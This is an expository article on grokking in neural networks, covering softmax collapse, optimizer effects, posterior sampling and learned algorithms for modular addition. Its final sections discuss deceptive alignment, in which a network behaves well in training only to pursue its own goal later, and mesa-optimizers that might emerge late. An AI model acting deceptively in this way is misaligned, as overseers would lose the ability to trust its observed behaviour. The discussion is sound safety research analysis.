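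Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this "softmax collapse" and showed that it can stop grokking. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, held-out accuracy began to rise but stopped once softmax collapse affected many training examples. The rise stopped earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers in the softmax. When they trained on only 40 percent of the sums, collapse came before any improvement in held-out accuracy.

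To check the cause, "Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" removed the gradient for the right answers from epoch 6,000 onward, when a network was partway through generalizing, and the network stopped improving. The paper also replaced the exponential in softmax with StableMax, a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks trained on 40 percent of the sums then grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose.

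Prieto and colleagues left open whether collapse also causes slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that it does in networks trained with cross-entropy. The spikes disappeared when they computed only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and kept the weights in 32-bit. After collapse, the gradient for the right answer is zero, but tiny gradients for the wrong answers remain. Because the gradients no longer cancel out, they push the last layer steadily in one direction, while v shrinks because they are so small. Eventually the lead of some right answer falls below the threshold, and its gradient returns about 40 times larger than the recent average. Adam is still dividing by a small √v, so it takes a huge step and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

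In the modular division runs in *Grokking or Glitching?*, each spike came with a jump in held-out accuracy, which reached 100 percent after 500,000 steps. The paper interprets the spikes as accidental disturbances that move the network to a different region, where training can resume.

Something other than rounding could also trigger slingshots. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the slingshot helps with learning*, explains slingshots in networks trained with hinge loss, which doesn't use softmax. Hinge loss is exactly zero once every right answer outscores the wrong ones by a set margin, so its gradient can also vanish and return.

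*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) removed the rounding error without changing the loss function. Its code keeps the small terms separate from the 1, so the right answer's gradient stays accurate. The slingshots disappeared, and the networks generalized at least as well as before.

| Task | Weight decay | Arithmetic | Held-out accuracy, standard code | Held-out accuracy, corrected code |
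|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b modulo 31 | Yes | 16-bit | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| a + b modulo 31 | Yes | 32-bit | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| a + b modulo 31 | Yes | 64-bit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| a² + b² modulo 97 | No | 32-bit | 61%, then 23% after a spike | 85% |

The differences on addition are modest, since accuracy with the standard code varied by 5 to 7 points between seeds. The spike had a much larger effect in the last row, where it did harm. Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes help when a network rescales its activations just before the output layer and has no weight decay. In such a network, each spike enlarges the weights without changing the scores, so later steps are smaller relative to the weights, much like lowering the learning rate.

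### Why rounding shouldn't matter to a sampler

Computing the loss with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changes neither the prior nor the exact-fit posterior. If training sampled from this posterior, the same share of networks would generalize at both precisions.

Rounding changes the loss, and therefore any posterior based on the loss, but by far too little to explain the results. Rounding to zero removes at most about 6 × 10^−8 from the loss on each example. Even if all 9,409 pairs modulo 97 were in the training set, the total would be less than 0.0006, so the posterior density proportional to exp(−nL) would change by less than 0.06 percent. Only a posterior that required losses near 10^−7 would be sensitive to the rounding. Gradient training is sensitive to it because only tiny gradients move the network once it fits the data, and Adam enlarges them.

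In some runs, the conflict with posterior sampling lasts until the end of training. A network that stops learning because of collapse won't generalize with more steps, so slow mixing can't explain its failure to generalize. If the arithmetic is accurate enough for training to continue, the network may still reach a typical posterior sample later, and the conflict may be limited to the plateau.

Even with accurate arithmetic, Adam's ε affects where training ends. With weight decay and the corrected code, the right answers' lead settled at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε of 10^−8, 10^−12 and 10^−16, close to the predicted ln(1/ε). Once the gradients are far below ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number, and weight decay of strength λ acts like an L2 penalty of strength ελ. In the addition task above, with about 480 training examples, λ = 1 and ε = 10^−8, this penalty corresponds to a Gaussian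 prior with a standard deviation of about 460 for each weight. Lowering ε to 10^−16 makes that standard deviation 10,000 times larger. The final network is therefore near the peak of a posterior whose prior depends on a constant meant only for numerical stability. Accuracy stayed at about 99 percent or higher across these settings, so the prior mattered little for generalization here.

### Larger scores, same answers

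Rounding can't explain every plateau. According to Barron et al., Nanda et al. and Varma et al. both used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid rounding problems, and their networks still took thousands of epochs to generalize. Prieto et al. attribute the delay itself to the growth in scores that cross-entropy encourages once a network fits its training data. If all the scores grow in proportion, the loss keeps falling but the network's answers stay the same, including its wrong answers on held-out data.

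In many networks, scaling up the weights scales up the scores. Prieto and colleagues found that after the networks fitted their data, the updates lined up closely with the current weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. They then built an optimizer, ⊥Grad, that removes this part of the gradient. If θ is the list of weights and g the gradient, it uses

g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ

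A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 percent held-out accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay. On modular addition, ⊥Grad led to generalization sooner than the best weight decay setting, and training and held-out accuracy reached 100 percent at almost the same time.

This result supports the view that training dynamics cause the delay. When scaling the weights only scales the scores, the part of the gradient that ⊥Grad removes can't change any answer, and removing it doesn't change the exact-fit posterior. Ordinary training with weight decay also ends at a generalizing solution, so it conflicts with posterior sampling only during the plateau. With plain gradient descent, ⊥Grad also keeps the weight norm almost constant, which makes it similar to the fixed-norm check by Zhang and colleagues. Both experiments remove the delay by preventing the weights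 from growing, but neither shows that the norm has to fall.

The explanation also fits the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained with squared error and no weight decay. Squared error has a target value for each output, so outputs that grow too large increase the loss.

### Layer normalization and the readout scale

Scale also matters inside a network. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) inserted layer normalization at different places in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Layer normalization is a standard component that shifts and rescales a layer's inputs to have a mean of zero and a fixed variance.

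Normalizing only the inputs to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has combined information across positions, made the network generalize fastest. Normalizing only the inputs to attention helped slightly. Normalizing only the attention inputs that determine where the network attends was harmful, and that network didn't generalize within 10,000 epochs.

To explain why normalization helps, Singh and colleagues took a network without it and measured the training loss after removing the size of the feed-forward inputs but not their direction. The loss was much higher while the network was memorizing and fell as it grokked. Memorization therefore relied on the size of these inputs, which normalization removes. But the same weights compute a different function after normalization, so normalization changes the prior as well as the training path. We therefore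 can't tell from its effect on speed which of these matters.

Higher learning rates made these transformers grok sooner. The learning rate looks like a cleaner test because it doesn't appear in the posterior, but common versions of AdamW multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, so raising the learning rate also increases the decay applied at each step.

The same problem affects the output (or readout) scale α, which Kumar and colleagues used to control the delay. They divided the learning rate by α² to keep training speed comparable across values of α. This works for squared error with plain gradient descent, where the gradient grows roughly as α². With cross-entropy and AdamW, the optimizer already cancels most of the effect of α on the step size, so dividing by α² slows training and weakens weight decay when α is large.

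When Singh and colleagues divided the learning rate by α², a larger α delayed grokking, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a fixed learning rate, grokking came sooner with a larger α. If Kumar and colleagues also divided the learning rate by α² for their transformer, raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 would have cut it almost eightfold, which could explain the longer delay without any change in laziness. Their experiments with plain gradient descent don't have this problem. The argument against posterior sampling at the first fit still holds, because the exact-fit posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate.

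### How the weights move on the plateau

The glass analogy implies that the weights almost stop moving once a network has memorized its data. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, a follow-up to the volume map involving several of the same researchers, tested this on x² + y modulo 67. The results were averaged over 20 runs of 10,000 epochs each.

The first measurement was the distance the weights moved in 20 epochs. It fell from about 1 at the start to about 0.01 by epoch 100, when the networks had memorized their data, and to about 0.0001 by the end. Networks trained with AdamW generalized around epoch 3,000, so the late rise in accuracy happened while the weights were moving very slowly.

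In a second measurement, the researchers trained a network for a chosen waiting time, made several copies, added tiny random noise to each during further training, and tracked the correlation between their weights. Copies made at the start drifted apart, stopped separating during the plateau, and separated further around the time they generalized. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost perfectly correlated for a long time. Physicists who study glass call this pattern aging, because a glass responds less to disturbances the longer it has existed.

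Aging is weaker evidence for a glass than it seems, because copies that start out identical and barely move will stay correlated in any network with small gradients, whatever made the gradients small. But the result is still relevant to whether a network leaves the plateau by chance. If it did, copies made after memorization should leave at different times and in different directions. Instead, they followed nearly the same path, as expected from steady drift. The researchers chose noise too weak to affect performance, so stronger batch noise might still separate the copies.

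The shape of the paths supports the same conclusion. The study compared the length of each path with the distance between its ends, using a measure that equals 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk. The measure fell to about 1 once the networks had memorized the training data. This counts against Kozyrev's picture of a random walk along the zero-loss surface, at least in these runs, which used the full training set at every step.

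### Why do random disturbances help?

The same study then swapped randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer whenever that layer's path became nearly straight, moving about 2 percent of the layer's weights each time. It reversed the swaps if the training loss rose above its initial value. Networks trained with Adam and these swaps generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Adding large Gaussian noise to the weights produced a similar speedup.

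The swaps didn't use held-out answers, although the researchers tuned every method's settings to make grokking as fast as possible. A swap doesn't change the norm of the layer's weights, or their density under a Gaussian prior that treats them all alike, so the swaps themselves can't have helped by shrinking the weights.

Slow mixing predicts this speedup. If generalizing solutions fill most of the low-loss space and the optimizer barely moves, extra random motion should bring the network to one sooner. But a disturbance also damages the fit to the training data, so the gradients grow again and Adam can make larger changes as it restores the fit. In networks close to softmax collapse, the disturbance could also restore gradients that rounding had removed. In both of these explanations, the speedup comes from renewed learning and doesn't depend on which solutions fill more space.

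Noise could also carry a network over a loss barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this in three-layer linear networks with two features to learn. From random starting weights, a network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a state that captured only one, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before escaping. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the theory of escape over a barrier predicts. But they varied only the learning rate, so they didn't test the effect of batch size.

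Ersoy and Wiesner had to put the network in the trap themselves, whereas ordinary grokking starts from random weights. Batch noise also can't explain grokking in networks trained without it. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) likewise describes the plateau as confinement followed by escape, with the learning rate controlling the damping, but presents the comparison with noisy physical systems as an analogy.

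Noise can affect the delay even without a barrier. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, model Adam as a steady drift plus noise that grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size. In their model, memorizing solutions form a shell around a core of generalizing ones, and drift and noise together carry the network inward. They derive how the delay depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the L2 penalty. Their model doesn't fit networks that grok while their weight norm rises.

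Ungrokking, in which a network returns to memorizing after some of its training data is removed, could help distinguish these explanations. If disturbances help only by speeding up mixing, they should also speed up ungrokking, provided that memorizing solutions fill more of the low-loss space on the smaller dataset. If disturbances specifically favour generalizing solutions, they should slow or prevent ungrokking.

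## After grokking, is the network a typical posterior sample?

A noisy training process can spend a long time on the plateau and still eventually sample from the posterior. Testing this requires comparing posterior samples with trained networks that already generalize. The two can agree in their outputs, their weights, or both.

### Same answers or same weights

If the posterior requires an exact fit, its density at a setting of the weights θ splits into two factors:

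p(θ | S) = P(f | S) × p(θ | f)

Here f is the function that θ computes, and p(θ | f) is the prior restricted to the weights that compute f. Training could produce each function as often as the posterior would, matching the first factor, but still arrive at weights that are unusual under p(θ | f).

Mingard and colleagues tested only the first factor. That test becomes very weak once a network has grokked modular addition. If generalizing functions hold nearly all the posterior mass, a posterior sample answers nearly every sum correctly, but so does any network that has learned the rule, whether a sampler or a minimizer produced it.

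A mismatch in the weights would count against the idea that training has reached the posterior as its stationary distribution, because that distribution is over the weights. It wouldn't refute prior-weighted sampling, which is a claim about functions. Two networks with the same answers may also respond differently to further training, so the mismatch could have visible effects later.

### Teaching two networks 500 new examples

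In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in the one-layer transformer from the volume map, which several of them had also worked on. They again used half of the sums modulo 67 as training data. They compared a network trained with AdamW to an "equilibrium network", which they obtained by Wang-Landau sampling and chose from the states with the most volume at its training loss. Both had a weight norm of 30 and answered every held-out sum correctly.

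Because volume at a fixed norm is proportional to prior mass, the equilibrium network can stand in for a typical posterior sample.

Zhang and colleagues then added new symbols to both networks' vocabularies and made 500 new examples with these symbols, either random or following a rule modulo 37. They trained each network on the old and new examples together until it got more than 99.8 percent of them right, then measured its accuracy on the original held-out sums. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

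| New examples | AdamW network | Equilibrium network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 75% | About 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | About 84% | Above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | About 97% | About 100% |

After learning the random examples, the AdamW network got about 560 of the 2,245 held-out sums wrong, compared with about 110 for the equilibrium network. Both still answered all the original training sums correctly. So a network can lose part of the rule without making any errors on its training data, as in ungrokking.

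Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to volume. In their view, the equilibrium network lies in a much larger region of good solutions, so it can move a long way without leaving that region.

### Nearly random matrices

They also compared the effective rank of the two networks' weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. To calculate the effective rank, you divide the singular values by their sum, take the entropy of the resulting proportions, and raise e to that power. The result is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and 128 if 128 are nonzero and all equal.

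The last column of the table below gives the approximate value from random-matrix theory for a matrix of the same shape with independent Gaussian entries.

| Matrix | AdamW network | Equilibrium network | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 2.2 | 96.8 | 103 |
| Attention keys | 7.2 | 97.4 | 103 |
| Attention values | 33.6 | 84.2 | 103 |
| Attention output | 36.2 | 83.5 | 103 |
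| Feed-forward input | 48.1 | 116.1 | 124 |
| Feed-forward output | 33.7 | 116.6 | 124 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the higher ranks as richer features, which leave the network with spare capacity for new examples. But the equilibrium network's ranks are close to those of random matrices, so much of the difference may come from weights that the task doesn't constrain.

The query matrix is the clearest case. In Nanda and colleagues' design, the transformer gives its answer at the position of a symbol that follows the two numbers and is the same in every sum. The query matrix affects the answer only through that symbol, so the training data constrain at most 128 of the matrix's 16,384 dimensions. A posterior sample leaves the others as random as in the prior, so the matrix has a high rank whatever features the network uses. Gradients also reach the matrix only through that symbol, so training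 can add a few strong directions that dominate the random starting values.

Unconstrained weights might still help preserve performance on the old task when the network learns new examples. The new examples have their own function symbol, and a nearly random query matrix already maps the old and new symbols to different queries. A matrix with an effective rank of 2.2 maps most symbols to similar queries, apart from scale, so learning the new examples may interfere more with the old task.

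Measurements of how far the weights moved are consistent with this. With the random examples, the equilibrium network's query matrix turned by about 33 degrees and the AdamW network's by 5. In the output layer, however, the AdamW network's weights turned more, by about 19 degrees compared with 10 for the equilibrium network. Much of the equilibrium network's movement may have been in directions that don't affect the old answers. Zhang and colleagues treat the link between rank and robustness as a correlation, and suggest changing the rank directly to test it.

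### How much two checkpoints can show

The ten seeds varied only the later training, and every run started from the same two networks, so the spread across seeds doesn't show how much one AdamW network differs from another. This matters more for forgetting than for the ranks, because forgetting could depend on the particular circuit a network has learned, while large matrices with mostly random entries all have nearly the same effective rank.

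The two networks also had different training losses, about 0.37 for the equilibrium network and 0.14 for the AdamW network, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 69 and 87 percent for the right answer. The AdamW network was more confident at the start, so a fair test of volume would compare networks at the same loss.

The AdamW network hadn't grokked in the usual sense either. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 120 epochs and rescaled its weights to norm 30 after each step, a setting that had nearly removed the delay in the earlier study. Their main comparison is therefore between a posterior sample and a network that learned the rule quickly. They report the results for ordinary AdamW networks in an appendix.

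Even so, the experiment changes how to interpret the earlier check at norm 30, in which trained networks stayed close to the states with the most volume. That check compared networks only by loss and accuracy, and these two networks have quite different weights despite similar loss and accuracy.

Ordinary grokked networks probably have atypical weights too, even if they compute the function that dominates the posterior. Over thousands of steps, weight decay should have removed most of the unneeded randomness that a posterior sample keeps.

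### Same features, different encodings

If training always ended in the same stationary distribution, networks that grokked should be statistically indistinguishable from networks that generalized without a delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* tests this by comparing networks that differ only in the scale of their starting weights, which determines whether they grok.

One task was addition modulo 113, which networks with one hidden layer learned from 70 percent of the sums. Both kinds of network learned the same features, and each hidden neuron responded mainly to a single frequency. The study measured how concentrated a neuron's weights are on a few waves, using a score that equals 1/2 when the sine and cosine of one frequency share the weights equally. The average score was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others. The other task was to classify patterns of tiny magnets as ordered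 or disordered, and the final neurons of both kinds of network tracked the energy of the pattern almost perfectly.

The encodings differed in how far they could be compressed, which the researchers measured by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero and recording how accuracy fell as they removed more. On modular addition, steadily trained networks became easier to compress as the starting weights got smaller, but the starting scale made little difference for grokked networks. The most compressible network lost only 5 percent of its accuracy when the researchers removed 95 percent of its weights. It reached about five times the compression of the grokked networks, but its weight decay was ten times stronger than in the main experiments.

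This pattern is hard to reconcile with sampling from the exact-fit posterior. Apart from any bias terms, multiplying all the weights of such a network by a constant doesn't change its answers or the order in which pruning removes weights. A wider or narrower Gaussian prior should therefore give equally compressible posterior samples. A posterior based on low loss could depend on the scale. But batch size affects neither posterior, and the extra compressibility also disappeared when the researchers raised it from 64 to 200. They found no such pattern in the magnet task.

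The study also found no relationship between compressibility and the local learning coefficient. So a network can be easier to prune without lying in a basin that has more posterior mass under the free-energy formula.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that add correctly can also use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two algorithms for modular addition that both start by placing the two numbers on a circle. Both reached 100 percent held-out accuracy.

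The clock algorithm adds the two angles, as in the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line. For a candidate answer c, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

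The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks make up for this weakness by using several circles with different frequencies. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy and three together gave 91.4 percent.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention pattern a transformer could learn, to see what determines which algorithm it ends up with. Networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the clock algorithm when it was mostly learned. Wider networks needed more learned attention to end up with the clock algorithm. The researchers suggest that attention matters because the clock algorithm has to multiply, which attention can do, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which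 the other layers easily compute.

This switch is compatible with posterior sampling, because attention and width are part of the architecture, so they affect the prior. If clocks take up more of parameter space when attention is learned, a posterior sampler would switch too. Sampling both kinds of transformer without training them would show whether the switch happens at the same point.

The distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms is disputed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reanalysed trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, including a supposed clock. It grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and found that two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in each group's inputs. In both kinds of model, these inputs formed the disc that the pizza algorithm produces. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but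 doesn't arise in practice. A network that received its two numbers through separate weights instead formed a torus in four dimensions.

These differences may not matter at a more abstract level, since all of these designs carry out the same approximate procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also found that, in networks that are deep or that learn to represent their inputs, the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Training rarely produces solutions that use only one frequency.

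So whether a grokked network is typical depends partly on the level of description. Circles and discs also don't cover every case. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to 100 percent accuracy, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones did. The number of frequencies would be a useful statistic for comparing trained networks with posterior samples, because researchers can count frequencies without first agreeing on what to call the algorithm.

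### Does the network settle after it generalizes?

A network that has just grokked may still be changing. In the modular addition experiments of *Grokking vs. Learning*, compressibility peaked shortly after the plateau, at 67 percent above its later level, and the neurons kept concentrating on single frequencies long after accuracy had stopped rising. The result of a comparison with the posterior could therefore depend on when researchers save the network.

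A network that has grokked can also later lose its ability to generalize. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studies this "anti-grokking" and proposes a warning sign that requires no data. The test is to shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and check for singular values far larger than a random matrix should have. Several measures that track grokking, including the weight norm, failed to detect the collapse.

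In the two-state model of sampling, a network rarely leaves the state with more volume. If generalizing solutions have more volume on a task where networks grok and later collapse, those networks can't be sampling as the model describes. If memorizing solutions have more volume, the grokked state was itself temporary. Either way, good held-out accuracy doesn't show that training has reached its stationary distribution.

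### When SGD has a posterior-like steady state

The best-known argument that SGD samples from a posterior relies on the randomness of its batches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its gradient noise stayed constant during training and were equally strong in every direction. Its stationary distribution would then be a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does.

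Cullen and colleagues give an approximate formula for the strength of this noise. If n is the number of training examples, B the batch size and C the covariance of the gradients on individual examples, the noise has covariance

(n − B)/(nB) × C

Nanda and colleagues' runs and the AdamW network in *The Grokked Illusion* used the full training set in every batch, so B equals n, the noise is zero, and the argument can't apply. Even in other runs, the noise doesn't stay constant, because C shrinks as the network fits its examples better.

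Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, weaken these assumptions. Late in training, the weights usually move away from their starting point more slowly than in an ordinary random walk, where distance grows with the square root of time. They model this as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through soil. Besides the local learning coefficient λ, the model uses a number called the spectral dimension, d, which describes how fast SGD spreads into the low-loss space around the network. The distance moved then grows like t^(d/2λ), and the rate of diffusion, measured over a length ξ, is

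D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

In a region where D is roughly constant, the steady state of SGD has a density proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the average training loss and a friction constant is set to 1. For m training examples and a prior ρ, Hennick and De Baerdemacker relate this density p to the posterior by

posterior ∝ ρ × p^(mD)

With 512 examples and D = 2, the exponent is 1,024. If one setting of the weights has a loss 0.01 lower than another, its posterior density is about 167 times as high, while its steady-state density is only half a percent higher.

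The result holds for plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, and only if a steady state exists. It doesn't cover Adam, which most grokking experiments use. Random labels could also keep the weights circulating, so that SGD never reaches an equilibrium.

### What the correction concedes

Hennick and De Baerdemacker explain their correction by saying that SGD concentrates in some areas more than the posterior does because it "simply cannot reasonably reach those areas" where the rest of the posterior lies. They thereby concede much of the case against prior-weighted sampling, because reachability belongs to the density term in the identity that separates volume from density, and the strong volume hypothesis sets that term to zero.

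The result also compares weights only within a region where λ is roughly constant, so it doesn't give the odds between a memorizing region and a generalizing one with a different λ. The prior ρ doesn't come from SGD. It appears only on the posterior's side of the relation, so the relation holds for any choice of ρ and can't show that SGD favours functions with more prior mass.

They tested the relation on 500 small networks that learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and an approximate posterior sampler ended up in each. SGD ended up in one cluster more often than the sampler did, but after the correction the two distributions almost agreed, with a divergence of 0.009. However, they chose the length ξ by checking how well the theory matched the SGD results. They also started the posterior sampler from solutions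 that SGD had found, so it was unlikely to reach distant regions that SGD never reaches.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their result explains the match Mingard and colleagues found. But Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped training when a network first fitted its data, well before the late stage the theory describes. The theory therefore can't explain that match without a further argument that the steady state had already formed by then.

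The theory only partly covers grokking. Hennick and De Baerdemacker saw the weights and the estimated learning coefficient jump suddenly in the grokking regime when batches were small enough, and they say the equation would need another term to describe such jumps. A related paper, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), studies how noise moves SGD among solutions with zero training loss, but only for losses that a power series can describe around every point. Networks whose activation functions lack this property would need a separate theory, according to the paper. These include networks that use the common ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, such as the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered.

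## What does grokking suggest about the objective a network holds when training stops?

Training has to stop at some step, whether or not the network has settled, and developers then use the network with its weights frozen. AI safety researchers have asked what grokking implies about the objective of such a network, meaning the internal criterion by which it ranks possible actions. This objective may differ from the one its developers intended, because several objectives can lead to the same behaviour on the training data.

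*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Both objectives succeed in training, so we can't tell from the training score which one the agent has.

This problem exists without grokking, but grokking shows that one computation can replace another while the answers on the training data stay the same. So even if we knew the agent's objective at step 10,000, its continued success in training wouldn't show that it still had that objective at step 100,000.

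### Two objectives and three stopping times

We can apply the two-state model of sampling to this case, with "go right" in place of memorizing and "get the coin" in place of generalizing. With the same illustrative numbers as before, 99 percent of agents start with "go right", and "get the coin" fills 1,000 times as much parameter space as "go right" does.

| Training stops at step | Agents with "get the coin" | Same share among agents that had "go right" at step 1,000 | Share under the posterior |
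|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If training stops at step 10,000, a forecast based on the posterior is wrong for nine agents in ten, while a check at step 1,000 that finds "go right" is still correct for about nine in ten of those agents. If training stops at step 1,000,000, the posterior forecast is almost always right and the early check is almost always wrong for those agents. Which evidence to trust therefore depends on how long training lasts compared with the time an agent takes to switch. That time averages 100,000 steps in the model and is unknown for real objectives.

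The model doesn't favour the intended objective either. If "go right" filled more of parameter space than "get the coin", and agents learned "get the coin" first, longer training would make them worse. Lyu and colleagues' "misgrokking", in which a network generalizes at first and later stops, shows that a late change can be for the worse.

In modular arithmetic, grokking times vary little between runs, which suggests steady drift more than random escape. If objectives changed in the same way, nearly all agents would switch at about the same step. Ten agents stopped before that step would all have the objective "go right", but further training would switch them all to "get the coin", so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an objective is final.

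A real network can also be between the two states. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped training late in the plateau, their network would have contained much of the circuit for addition but still done badly on new sums. So finding the circuit for an objective in a network doesn't establish that this circuit determines the network's behavior in new situations.

### Does the path matter?

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call training path-dependent to the extent that a network's behaviour is sensitive to the details of training. If path dependence is high, predicting the final network requires working out what it learns first and how that affects what it learns next. If path dependence is low, similar runs produce the same result, and a prior and the data are enough to predict it. Hebbar and Hubinger list grokking-like transitions that "wipe out early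 circuits" among the possible reasons for low path dependence. They are mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low.

Low path dependence would make checks during training less useful. Suppose researchers can confirm that a network answers questions honestly, but only while it is still fairly weak. If path dependence is high, a network that passes the check will probably remain honest as it improves. One of Hebbar and Hubinger's diagrams shows the opposite case, in which a component that arises late destroys the circuits behind a safety property that had looked stable. In another diagram, a grokking-like path may lead from one apparent end state to the other, but training stops before the network follows it. The same training process could look highly path-dependent if training stops early and hardly path-dependent if it stops later.

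They also ask whether networks that are consistent between runs tend to be inconsistent over time. Modular addition fits that pattern, since different runs usually reach the same answers, even if they use different frequencies, but each network's answers to held-out sums change completely during training.

Low path dependence is a different claim from prior-weighted sampling, although the two often appear together. If the posterior gave two objectives a probability of 50 percent each, a perfect sampler would return each in half the runs, and the random seed would determine which. An optimizer could also reach the same improbable solution every time, as networks on the plateau do if the volume map of modular arithmetic is right.

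A commenter on the post argued that the outcome of training can depend strongly on the path it takes, even when different random seeds give the same result. If only one in 10^15 random starts leads to a different kind of network, a simple change to early training might still produce that rare kind. Doing so takes only about 50 bits of selection, which the commenter thinks such a change could easily supply.

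The commenter's example was a small network that learned to separate two classes of points. Training it for about 100 steps with an L1 penalty, which favours weights of exactly zero, and then removing the penalty produced a boundary between the classes that lasted at least 5,000 more steps. The commenter said a random start would be extremely unlikely to lead to such a network. Another commenter agreed that training can probably be nudged in this way but would not call this path dependence, because the path hardly matters in normal training runs.

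Five thousand steps is short compared with many grokking plateaus, so the boundary might have changed eventually. But whether the effect is permanent makes no difference to a developer who stops training at that point. The example also limits what prior-weighted sampling could guarantee, since that claim has little bearing on networks whose developers change the penalty or the data partway through training.

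### The role of grokking in the argument about deception

Hubinger's talk uses the distinction to estimate how likely deceptive alignment is. A deceptively aligned network has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. During training, it would behave exactly like a network with the intended objective, so Hubinger asks which of the two training is biased towards. Hubinger cites grokking and the results of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the path training takes matters little, and leans slightly toward this view, but also works through the alternative.

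If the path doesn't matter, kinds of network can be compared by fixed properties. Hubinger chooses two. Simplicity is how little information it takes to specify an algorithm in the weights, and speed is how little computation the algorithm needs when it runs. Any network that performs well needs a good model of the world and some way to plan, so the main difference in simplicity lies in the objective:

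- A network that has the intended objective directly must specify all of it.
- A network that aims at whatever its developers want must specify precisely where to find that out.
- A deceptive network can have almost any simple long-term goal and work out the desired behaviour as it runs.

The deceptive network is therefore the simplest if the intended objective is complicated enough. But it is slower, because it has to reason about why it should behave well. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed, partly because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalize badly.

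Grokking gives this argument less support than it seems to. The talk's two pieces of evidence concern different stopping times. Mingard and colleagues mostly tested networks when they first fit the training data, and at that point a network that will later grok is still memorizing. If networks reach simple solutions only after a long plateau, ranking solutions by simplicity doesn't predict which one a network will have when training stops earlier.

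Hubinger also estimates the probability of each kind of network from its simplest member. This can favor the wrong kind when the one with the simpler member has far fewer members, as generalizing functions do compared with memorizing functions in modular arithmetic. Whether the estimate works for objectives depends on how much parameter space each kind of network fills, and neither grokking nor the talk establishes that.

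A questioner pointed out that grokking in the talk's example doesn't happen without weight decay. Hubinger suggested that weight decay may bring out a preference for simplicity that the architecture already has, or that the gradient without weight decay is too weak to change the network. Some networks do grok without weight decay, but if the gradient is too weak, a network could also keep the objective it learned first, however simple the alternative is.

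In his talk, Hubinger predicts deception whether or not the path training takes matters, so his conclusion doesn't depend on grokking. Grokking is evidence about which of his two arguments applies. In the argument for the case where the path matters, a network acquires rough goals early in training that usually lead to good behaviour. Once it understands how training works, turning these into long-term goals gives it a reason to do whatever training rewards, which quickly improves its performance.

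### Could an optimizer arrive late?

The blog post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (orthonormal, 2022) gives a more direct analogy. It considers an agent that has memorized the best action for every situation in a complicated environment and keeps training under some pressure toward simplicity. A circuit that looks for regularities and makes plans could be much simpler than the memorized table of actions. The circuit could replace the table's entries wherever both give the same action, as long as the circuit and the description of where to use it are, in total, simpler than those entries.

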